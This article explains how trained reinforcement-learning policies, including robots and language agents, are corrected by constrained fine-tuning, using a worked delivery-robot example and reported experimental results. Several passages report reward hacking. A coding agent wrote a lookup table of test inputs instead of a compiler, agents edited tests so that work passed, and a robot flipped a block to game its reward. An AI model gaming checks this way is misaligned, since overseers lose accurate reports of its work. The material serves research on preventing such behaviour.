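# Correcting a trained policy's unwanted behaviour by constrained fine-tuning

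## The problem: an agent that succeeds in the wrong way

Correcting a trained policy by constrained fine-tuning means training an existing agent a little further so that it drops one unwanted behaviour and keeps the rest. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated vehicle or a language model that writes software. Usually it already reaches its goal, but its makers object to how it does so. In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has learned from varied human examples to hand over a knife. It completes the handover, but sometimes handle first and sometimes blade first. The subject is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores for what it does. It also draws heavily on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying recorded examples.

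### Terms

At each step, an agent observes the *state*, such as the angles of its joints and the position of a cup, and takes an *action*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. It is usually a neural network, and usually gives a probability to every available action instead of naming a single one. A *trajectory* is the sequence of all the states and actions in one complete run.

After each action, the environment produces a number called the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory is the *return*. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines the agent's goal as maximizing the return. A *cost* is a separate number that counts unwanted events, such as collisions. The *route* is the way an agent reaches its goal, which need not involve physical movement. For example, a coding agent can take two different routes to make all the tests pass: repairing the program or editing the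 tests.

A *demonstration* is a recorded example of behaviour that somebody judged acceptable, often made by a person steering the robot by remote control. A policy can learn from demonstrations alone, without any reward, by imitating the recorded action in each recorded state.

*Fine-tuning* starts from the weights of a trained network and continues the optimisation under what *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) calls a "newly specified behavioral objective". *Amendment* here means fine-tuning to change one behaviour and keep the others. The *original policy* is the policy before amendment. The alternative is *retraining*, which goes back to the starting point and trains a new policy on corrected data or a corrected reward.

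### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels through a building. It earns a reward of 10 for each delivery and loses 1 for every step. On one job, it reaches a junction where it can cross a wet floor or go around it. Crossing the wet floor counts as one unit of cost.

| Route | Steps | Return | Cost | How often the original policy takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the wet floor | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 1 | 99% |
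| Long, around it | 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | 1% |

On average, the original policy earns 3.97 and makes 0.99 wet crossings per delivery. It also handles the robot's other jobs, which are on dry floors, and nobody complains about those.

An amended policy will choose differently at the junction, and it helps to have a number for how differently. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions over the same actions:

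$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on actions that Q makes unlikely. It also depends on which distribution is P and which is Q. Suppose the amended policy crosses the wet floor 10% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence at the junction is 3.82 from the amended policy to the original and 2.22 from the original to the amended policy.

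The gap between the two directions widens if the amended policy never crosses the wet floor. The divergence from amended to original is then 4.61, but from original to amended it is infinite, because the original policy gives 99% probability to an action that now has probability zero. Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, where they trained a "student" policy to stay near a "teacher" and the penalty became infinite if the student never took the only action the teacher would take. The choice of which direction to limit therefore determines whether the new policy may give up an old action completely.

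### Why the outcome says nothing about the route

A reward that depends only on the outcome gives the same score to any two trajectories that end the same way. If the robot were rewarded only for delivery, both routes would earn 10, and the robot would settle on whichever it happened to learn first.

In practice, rewards also favour speed, so when two routes both succeed, the quicker one scores higher. Precautions take extra steps, such as going round a puddle or checking a result before reporting it. The delivery robot loses 1 point per step, so crossing the wet floor scores 3 points more than going round it. Many training methods favour speed even without a step penalty, because they discount later rewards. At a discount of 5% per step, a reward of 10 is worth about 7.4 after six steps and 6.3 after nine. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) used a graded scale for agents that solve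 puzzles by experiment, with a score of 1.00 for success within three turns and 0.25 for success after sixteen or more. A language model read those scores as evidence about which strategies work, and no gradient update optimised them directly, but the scale still ranks a quick success above a slow one regardless of how the agent saved time.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in coding agents. It set them 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and tests that each covered one feature, which the agents could run while they worked. The experimenters held back further tests that combined the same features and added no new requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. This gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile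 rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though with a lot of scatter. One agent that was asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too strong, because a program whose features work individually but fail together may just be unfinished. The lookup table is harder to excuse as unfinished work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined the runs and found that frontier coding agents tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it on hard problems, but rarely attempt this on easy ones. The delivery arithmetic would lead us to expect this, since a shortcut saves more when the honest route is long.

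Evaluation that records only the outcome misses the same unwanted behaviour that training does. Wang and colleagues reported two figures for each robot policy: how often it completed the task, and how often it completed the task by an acceptable route. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, where the robot could go left or right, the original policy completed every run and took the wanted route in 50% of them. On a task with four routes between pillars, the figures were 86% and 21.5%. The experimenters treated each route in turn as the wanted one and averaged the results, so the second figure must equal the completion rate divided by the number of routes. Still, on the block-pushing task, a policy that always went left, one that always went right, and any mixture of the two could all have the same 100% completion rate.

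### Three faults that look alike

An inspector sees the delivery robot cross the wet floor 99 times in 100. At least three histories could have produced this behaviour, and they need different corrections.

The robot may have copied a flawed habit, perhaps because staff steered it by remote control to produce its demonstrations and most of them cut across. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, studied a robot arm with this kind of fault. It had to place one cup inside another, and it learned from 100 clean demonstrations and 30 in which the operator approached and inserted the cup properly but released it badly, so that it shook, collided or tipped over. Two policies of different design, each trained on this mixture, succeeded in 2 and 5 of 20 trials, while their counterparts trained only on clean demonstrations succeeded in 19 and 20. The flawed demonstrations made up less than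 a quarter of the data but were enough to make most trials fail. Developers can't correct such a policy by fixing its reward, because it was trained without one. It lacks an example of the right action at the moment of release.

Alternatively, the reward may have favoured a shortcut, as the step penalty does in the table above. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the standard example in *Specification gaming*. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as designed. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Amendment is harder in such cases because the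 old reward still favours the shortcut. If someone teaches the delivery robot to go round the wet floor and then resumes training on the original reward, the 3-point advantage of the shortcut will lead it to cross the floor again.

The training may also have been sound when it was done. For example, the floor may have been dry during training and become wet only after the cleaners changed their hours. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation, in which a policy trained for high reward must meet a safety requirement that its training left out. Its example is a driver who reaches the destination by speeding. The old demonstrations may be good by the standard of their day, and the old reward may describe the task correctly as far as it goes. Neither includes the new requirement, so somebody has to state it in a form that training can use.

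The boundaries between these faults are not sharp. The knife-handling robot copied its blade-first handover from demonstrations, which makes the handover a habit, but the people who recorded the demonstrations may have had no objection to it until the robot moved into a home. The delivery robot's network could have identical weights whether its designers forgot about wet floors or did not have any yet.

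### The amendment problem

Write $\pi_0$ for the original policy and $\pi$ for the amended one, $J_R$ for expected return, $J_C$ for expected cost, and $d$ for the highest expected cost that anyone will accept. In its simplest form the problem is to find a policy $\pi$ with

$$J_C(\pi) \le d \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) \approx J_R(\pi_0).$$

Verma and colleagues state it this way, with the two returns exactly equal. The ceiling applies to an average, so with $d = 0.1$ the delivery robot may still cross the wet floor on one delivery in ten.

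The equal-return version has no solution for the delivery robot. Every crossing it avoids loses 3 points, so with a ceiling of 0.1 the best possible return at this junction is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, against 3.97 before. Requiring equal return makes sense where several routes earn about the same and differ only in safety, which is the setting Verma and colleagues have in mind. Where the safe route is worse by the old measure, the makers have to accept the loss there and instead require the robot's behaviour on its other jobs to stay fixed.

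One way to require that is to limit the distance between the two policies. Nazari and colleagues optimise the student's objective subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the teacher. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a trained policy with a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger, then use the record of those takeovers to repair the policy while changing it as little as possible. But the delivery robot needs a big change at one junction and none elsewhere, and a single limit on average divergence that is tight enough to protect its behaviour in the dry corridors may also prevent the repair. Nazari and colleagues faced a version of this problem and changed their measure so that the student could disagree completely with the teacher in a chosen percentage of the states it visits.

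Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, count starting points instead of measuring distance. Their example is a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from almost everywhere in the house but dawdles when it starts in the kitchen. A repair that fixes the kitchen may break the living room. They divide the starting states into those from which the original policy succeeds, $S^{s}$, and those from which it fails, $S^{f}$, and ask for a policy that

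- succeeds from as much of $S^{f}$ as possible, and
- still succeeds from every state in $S^{s}$.

This problem always has a solution, because the original policy satisfies the second condition. That policy may be the only solution, in which case the amendment achieves nothing. Unlike a KL limit, Lu and colleagues' method does not allow a few old successes to go wrong in exchange for many repairs.

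### Why not train again

Deleting the bad demonstrations or correcting the reward, then retraining from scratch, is sometimes the cleaner remedy. But retraining a large policy takes a lot of compute, and Wang and colleagues point out that it must be repeated for each new choice of acceptable route.

The original training data may also be unavailable when someone wants to train further. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) lists storage, privacy, licensing and deployment conditions as possible reasons. Fine-tuning is harder without this data, because an agent can quickly lose skills that the data no longer reinforces. The original reward may be unavailable too. A company that buys a trained controller gets a file of weights, but the reward may be undocumented, or the controller may have been trained without one.

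Retraining also produces a new policy, so its makers would have to repeat the testing that the old one had been through, even for behaviour that was fine. Nazari and colleagues argue that practitioners distrust a policy that scores well but departs far from established procedure, and that many real tasks need only a small correction. They give the example of an autopilot that meets turbulence. Replanning the flight from scratch might send the aircraft far off its course, while a small adjustment keeps the path and arrival time close to what everyone expected.

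### Repair rate and regression rate

An overall success rate does not reveal whether an amendment has kept what worked. Take 100 starting states. The original policy succeeds from 70 of them and fails from 30. The amended policy fixes 24 of the failures and loses 7 of the successes, so success rises from 70 to 87. Two further numbers describe what happened underneath:

- The *repair rate* is the share of the original policy's failures that the amended policy gets right: 24 / 30 = 80%.
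- The *regression rate* is the share of the original policy's successes that the amended policy gets wrong: 7 / 70 = 10%.

An amendment that fixed 17 failures and broke nothing would also end at 87. So would one that fixed all 30 failures and broke 13 cases that used to work. An operator who relied on those 13 cases would not consider these two amendments equivalent. In general, if the original success rate is $s$, the repair rate $r$ and the regression rate $g$, the new success rate is $s(1-g) + (1-s)r$. The better the original policy was, the more successes a given regression rate removes and the fewer failures there are to repair. At 95% success, a regression rate of 10% removes 9.5 percentage points, while repairing every failure adds only 5.

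Zhang and colleagues used the same two rates. Over three simulated tasks, their method raised mean success from 68.2% to 90.3%, with a repair rate of 81.2% and a regression rate of 5.0%. Two weakened variants of the method had similar success rates, 82.0% and 81.3%, but the first repaired 71.3% of failures and broke 12.9% of successes, while the second repaired 59.6% and broke 9.7%.

The word "regression" comes from the software industry, where it means a decline after an update (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). Work on image classifiers calls a newly broken case a negative flip. Papers use different denominators to compute the rate of such cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all cases, which would give 7% in the example above. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*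 (2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 10% and matches the regression rate defined here.

Both rates depend on what counts as success. If the delivery robot succeeds whenever the parcel arrives, the original policy has no failures to repair at that junction, and a policy that goes round will show no improvement. Success therefore has to mean arriving by an acceptable route. The rates also assume that rerunning a policy from the same starting state gives the same result. If a policy succeeds by chance nine times in ten from every starting state, comparing two sets of its own runs will show a repair rate of about 90% and a regression rate of about 10%.

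## Stating the correction as a constraint

One way to correct the delivery robot is to limit the number of wet crossings it makes and train it to earn as much reward as it can within that limit. This keeps the old reward and avoids having to decide how many late parcels are as bad as one crossing, but it requires a reliable way to detect crossings.

### The constrained decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds at least one cost function and a limit on its expected total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, call a policy feasible if it respects every limit, and look for the feasible policy with the highest return:

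$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

This removes the requirement to match the original policy's return, which the delivery robot could not do. With $d = 0.1$, the robot does best by crossing on 10% of runs, which gives the return of 1.3 calculated earlier.

The best policy here chooses at random whether to cross, because a robot that always crosses breaks the limit and one that never crosses earns only 1. This is typical of constrained problems. Without constraints, there is always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is not true in general when there are constraints.

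### A price on each crossing

Most methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on cost. The *Lagrangian* combines reward and cost into one score, using a number $\lambda \ge 0$ called the *multiplier*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R - \lambda C$. For the delivery robot, this gives:

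| Multiplier | Short route, across the wet floor | Long route, around it | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Short |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Short |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Long |

The route that maximizes $L$ changes from crossing to going round when the multiplier passes 3, which is the return that the robot gives up by going round. At exactly 3, $L$ equals 1.3 however often the robot crosses. This is also the best return under the limit, because constrained decision processes have no duality gap, even though they are not convex problems. But at 3 every mixture of the two routes maximizes $L$, and at any other multiplier only one route does, so no multiplier singles out the 10% policy.

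*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this point with a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. Depending on the weights, the agent either settles in one region for good or returns to the base as often as it can, except at one setting where every policy scores the same.

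### The training loop

Since nobody knows the right price in advance, training has to find it. The usual procedure is the *primal-dual* method, which adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) in turn. Starting from a trained policy, it works like this:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of each trajectory.
2. Average the costs to estimate $J_C$.
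3. Update the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the reward $R - \lambda C$.
4. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
5. Repeat with the new policy and multiplier.

The penalty weight increases while the policy's unwanted behaviour exceeds the limit. Once the behaviour falls below the limit, the weight decreases and the reward regains influence.

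Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the robot fully adapts to the new $\lambda$ in every round. The original policy makes 0.99 crossings per run, which is 0.89 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.89. The robot still prefers to cross, and $\lambda$ climbs to 1.79, 2.69 and then 3.59. The robot now goes round every time, which puts it 0.1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 2.99 and the robot crosses again. That raises $\lambda$ to 3.89, and the robot goes round for nine rounds before it next crosses. Over each cycle of ten rounds the robot crosses exactly 10% of the time, but no single policy in the cycle crosses at that rate.

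Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this switching in their patrolling simulation. Their policy also took time to relearn after each change in the multiplier. In one case the multiplier passed its threshold at about the 382,000th run, but the behaviour didn't change until about the 390,000th, and the agent broke its limit in between. Someone who stops the loop and deploys the latest network could therefore get a robot that always crosses. The average of the constrained quantity during training is no evidence about that network, so its makers have to freeze the network and measure the quantity again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy the multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. The multiplier then serves as a running tally, and the robot crosses when it has made enough dry deliveries to keep its average within the limit.

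The loop also has to run a policy already known to be unsafe, because it learns the cost of wet crossings by having the policy make them. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of these unsafe runs by fine-tuning a pretrained robot model inside a learned video simulator, which predicts task progress and collision risk.

### Limiting each step

In the primal-dual method, the multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, so the policies along the way may break the limit even if the last one respects it. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies close to the limit too. It computes a fresh multiplier at every update. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the next one by solving

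$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr]\\ \text{subject to}\;& J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d,\\ & \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.\end{aligned}$$

The *advantage* $A_R(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with the current policy's average return from that state. $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions that the new one would choose. The second line therefore predicts the new policy's cost from data collected with the current one. That prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the third line limits the average KL divergence between them. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*.

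For the delivery robot, with $\delta = 0.01$ and the junction as the only state, one update can lower the probability of crossing from 99% to about 97.3%. Lowering it to 10% takes about 17 updates. The constraint limits only how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, so many updates can take it far from the original. Limiting that total distance requires a separate constraint.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update the expected cost is at most

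$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This bound is very loose at common settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it allows the policy to exceed its limit by 1,400, while an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. Even with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows an excess of 14.

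The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Simulated bodies, from a single point to a simple humanoid, earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. Others collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout. The primal-dual method usually brought the cost close to the limit eventually, but often over- or under-corrected before then. For example, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at around the 350th iteration, when its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

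All these agents learned from scratch, whereas an amendment starts from a policy that already breaks the limit. CPO's guarantee of staying near the limit assumes that the starting policy satisfies it. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only lowers the constraint cost. Nearly all of the delivery robot's 17 updates would be recovery steps, which don't reward delivering parcels.

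Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, designed their method to start from an existing policy. They run the policy and label each trajectory good if its cost is acceptable and its return is high, or bad if its cost is excessive or its return is low. Training then moves the policy towards the good trajectories and away from the bad, without a multiplier. In six simulated tasks, they started from a policy trained with a cost limit of 28 and tightened the limit to 18. Their method met the new limit and earned more reward than the other constrained methods they tested.

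It would work poorly on the delivery robot, though. The algorithm counts a return as low if it is more than one standard deviation below the average. The original policy's returns average 3.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a dry delivery, with a return of 1, counts as bad along with the wet ones. The method needs some trajectories that are safe and still earn a good return, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails where these are hard to produce.

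### Average limits and rules without exceptions

A limit of 0.1 expected crossings constrains the average across deliveries, but does little to constrain any particular one. A robot can meet the limit by crossing on a random tenth of its runs, or by crossing every time it visits one office in ten, in which case the people in that office may see no improvement. An average may be fine for limiting motor wear or battery use, but it is the wrong kind of limit for a rule that the robot must never carry hot liquid over a wet floor.

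Setting $d = 0$ rules out violations in principle, because cost can't be negative and so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. But training sees only a sample of runs. If the robot still crosses once in a thousand runs, a batch of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no crossing. The estimated cost is then zero, the multiplier doesn't change, and the update contains no information about the remaining fault. Most neural-network policies that choose from a list of actions also give every action at least a tiny probability, so their probability of a violation can approach zero without reaching it.

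Recent work on robots reports the same weakness. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements (vision-language-action models), criticises Lagrangian fine-tuning for leaving some violations in place or making the robot too cautious. Its alternative estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its present state, then trains it to pursue the reward if so and to recover when it is near unsafe states. Compared with SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised task success by 0.13. The improvement is large, but it does not guarantee that the constraint always holds. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves safety dependent on the model's probabilities, and adds a layer that enforces the constraint while the robot acts.

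### Penalties set by hand

A developer could skip the learned multiplier and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. At the delivery robot's junction, any penalty above 3 stops the crossings. But if the building has another wet junction where the detour loses 5 points, a penalty of 4 will stop the crossings at the first junction but not at the second. If the limit on crossings were zero, a learned multiplier would keep rising as long as crossings occurred at either junction.

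Achiam and colleagues found that the useful range of fixed penalties can be very narrow. Their simulated four-legged robot collected reward with a penalty of 1 but engaged heavily in the penalised behaviour, while a penalty of 5 made it avoid that behaviour but kept it from learning to earn any reward.

Searching for penalty weights gets harder with more requirements. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, with a full training run for every combination. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 runs met them and performed well on the main task. With all three, none of the 343 runs did. A finer grid might have found a good combination, but even with seven weights, each added requirement multiplies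 the number of runs by seven.

Roy and colleagues therefore propose specifying behaviour directly through constraints. Each constraint limits how often a yes-or-no event happens, such as the character being in lava at a given step. A limit of 0.01 means the character may spend at most 1% of its time in lava. A designer can choose that number before any training, whereas the right penalty weight depends on the rest of the task. The method worked well for one constraint at a time. With five at once, the character obeyed them all but stopped trying to reach the goal. Requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, as another constraint, solved the problem.

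Constraints that take a long time to satisfy also caused problems. When the character was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier grew without limit and training collapsed. Rescaling the weights on the reward and the constraints to add up to 1 kept training stable, and the character could recover once a feasible constraint replaced the impossible one.

Fixed penalties still make sense when the designer understands the environment well. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a fixed multiplier in a small cleaning world. It also derives a formula for the level of performance on the true objective that a hard cap on the cost would guarantee in that world, though few real tasks have such a formula. It leaves training under a hard cap to future work.

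With either approach, the designer must still decide what to count. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, recommend keeping the reward simple and putting special requirements into constraints. Besides total cost, their method can limit how often the agent visits a state, how likely it is to take an action, and which transitions it makes. For the delivery robot, the designer could limit time spent on wet tiles, the probability of turning towards them, or steps from dry floor to wet. None of these limits helps if the floor sensor misses shallow puddles, because the robot may learn to cross those. Where nobody can write a detector, the designer can instead fit a cost function to people's comparisons of trajectories.

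### Constraints in group-relative training

Developers often fine-tune language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It runs the policy several times from the same starting point and scores each trajectory against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Trajectories that score above the group average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Using the group average avoids training a second network to predict returns, but it complicates the use of a multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two ways of adding costs. One combines reward and cost into $R - \lambda C$ and then standardises the result. The other standardises reward and cost separately before combining them.

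The delivery robot shows why the order matters. If we combine first, a wet run scores $4 - \lambda$ and a dry run scores 1, a gap of $3 - \lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of this gap, so the push towards crossing is as strong at $\lambda = 2.9$ as at $\lambda = 0$, then reverses abruptly at 3. If we standardise first, the push is proportional to $1 - \lambda$, so it weakens steadily as $\lambda$ rises. It reverses at 1 instead of 3 because standardising has changed the units. A learned multiplier can adjust to the new threshold, but a developer who had worked out a fixed penalty of 3 would need to recalculate it.

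Combining the terms before standardising them causes a further problem when there are several constraints. All the terms share one divisor, so raising the multiplier for one constraint also changes the weight of the others. Constrained GRPO therefore standardises each term before combining them.

Girgis and colleagues tested it on a model that could already drive, which makes this experiment close to an amendment. They took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained it to imitate human driving, and fine-tuned it to make progress along its route. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic, each at a rate of 99%. These are the scores on difficult test scenes recorded from real driving:

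| | Original policy | Fixed equal weights | Constrained, combined first | Constrained, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.953 | 0.908 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| Progress along route | 0.836 | 0.954 | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Overall score | 0.651 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.774 |

The fixed-weight training in this table also used separately standardised scores, but the resulting policy drove further along its route and left the road more often. Constrained GRPO corrected much of the original policy's worst fault but lost some progress along the route. It still missed the 99% target on the drivable area by about six points, so a policy may not meet its training limit in new scenes. A Lagrangian method with a separate value network did slightly worse overall on the real scenes (0.737) and slightly better on synthetic ones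 (0.536 against 0.516).

A constraint can also protect a skill from a new objective. Girgis and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and making correctness a constraint. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% of the problems right with answers of about 257 tokens. A version trained with a weighted combination of the same goals shortened its answers to 127 tokens but got only 76.8% right.

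### Penalising the path and rewarding the outcome

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies penalties to language agents that act in the world, for example by phoning a bank to resolve a customer's dispute. Such an agent should call only during business hours, complete the bank's authentication steps and stop calling people who don't answer. A reward for resolving the dispute doesn't penalise the agent for breaking these rules, and breaking them may even make success more likely.

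Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a score for each action. A simple program checks the action against the state in which the agent took it. If the action breaks a rule, the program penalises the tokens that produced it. If the action fulfils an obligation, such as checking a precondition, the program gives those tokens a credit. Like constrained GRPO, the method standardises the two kinds of score separately. But its penalty weight is chosen by hand, with no target rate and no multiplier to adjust it.

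The per-action score also addresses a weakness of group-relative training. If every trajectory in a group gets the same reward, each one equals the group average, all advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing. This happens when every attempt at a hard task fails, and again when every attempt at an easy one succeeds. Write $O$ for the outcome reward, $\Phi$ for the score on the path and $\beta$ for its weight. The variance within a group is then

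$$\text{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi).$$

When all outcomes are equal, the first and last terms vanish and only the variance of the path score remains. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail the hidden test, but one also edited the test files. All four get the same outcome reward, but the path score makes the tampering less likely next time.

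Li and Shi give four rules for designing such penalties:

1. **Penalise specific bad actions, never a lack of progress.** An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should only influence how the agent does the task.
3. **Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** Otherwise the agent learns what to avoid but gets no push towards the alternative.
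4. **Make sure the agent can find the compliant action and can't fake it.** They start training with a few compliant demonstrations, and use fixed rules instead of a learned judge.

One of their experiments supports using fixed rules. They replaced the rule program with a critic, a copy of the model that judged its own actions. The critic caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Agents trained with the rules averaged 0.38 violations per episode and succeeded in a third of tasks, though with wide variation between runs. Those trained with the critic averaged 0.94 violations and never succeeded.

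The main test on a public benchmark used TerminalBench, in which an agent solves tasks by typing shell commands. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the penalties and five times on the outcome alone. Violations, such as deleting files destructively, fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agents weren't avoiding violations just by doing less. Task success was 9.7% with the penalties and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. But both rates are too low to show whether a capable agent would keep its skills. Results on simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks are somewhat reassuring, because success stayed high while violations fell to nearly zero.

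The evidence for the second rule comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems. They penalised every failed proof step and gave no reward for finishing. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid every penalty by attempting no steps. They call this the *inaction trap*. Adding a credit for progress rescued only one run of three. Failed steps are a normal part of finding a proof, so this penalty was harsher than one on wet crossings would be. Still, a delivery robot that lost points for wet crossings and earned nothing for deliveries could do no better than stay in the depot. A company that bought a controller without its reward function, and has only a list of forbidden actions, faces this problem unless it finds some other way to keep the robot working.

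RLVP trains constraints into an agent while it learns its task, rather than repairing a finished agent. Li and Shi compared agents trained with and without penalties. They did not try to remove a settled bad habit from a trained agent, so their results contain no repair or regression rates. A settled habit would also be harder for this method to correct, because penalties help a group-relative learner only if some runs in the group break the rule and others don't. The original delivery robot crosses the wet floor 99% of the time, so all eight runs in a group will cross it 92% of the time. When that happens, they all receive the same penalty, and the policy learns nothing about the junction.

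## Supplying the replacement behaviour with demonstrations

Demonstrations can correct the delivery robot where trial and error fails. The original policy almost never avoids the wet floor, but a person can supply examples by steering the robot round it a few times. Demonstrations also help when people can show a behaviour, such as letting go of a cup without tipping it over, but can't write a cost function for it.

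### What a prohibition leaves open

Penalising one action makes others more likely, but the penalty doesn't determine which. Suppose the delivery robot at the junction can also stop at the edge of the wet floor. It crosses 99% of the time, stops 0.9% of the time and goes round 0.1% of the time. If training only lowers the network's score for crossing, the other two options keep their ratio of nine to one. Once the robot no longer crosses, it stops on 90% of its runs and goes round on 10%. More training with a reward for deliveries could fix this, but without a reward the robot would keep stopping on most runs.

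The problem is worse for a robot arm, whose actions are continuous. Penalising one bad way of releasing a cup leaves countless other ways to release it, and most of those may tip the cup over too.

### A barrier between two routes

Even with the right reward, fine-tuning may never reach the new route. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) explain why in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*. In topology, two trajectories with the same start and end belong to the same *homotopy class* if one can bend gradually into the other without touching a barrier. Cao and colleagues count any set of heavily penalised states as a barrier, even without a physical obstacle.

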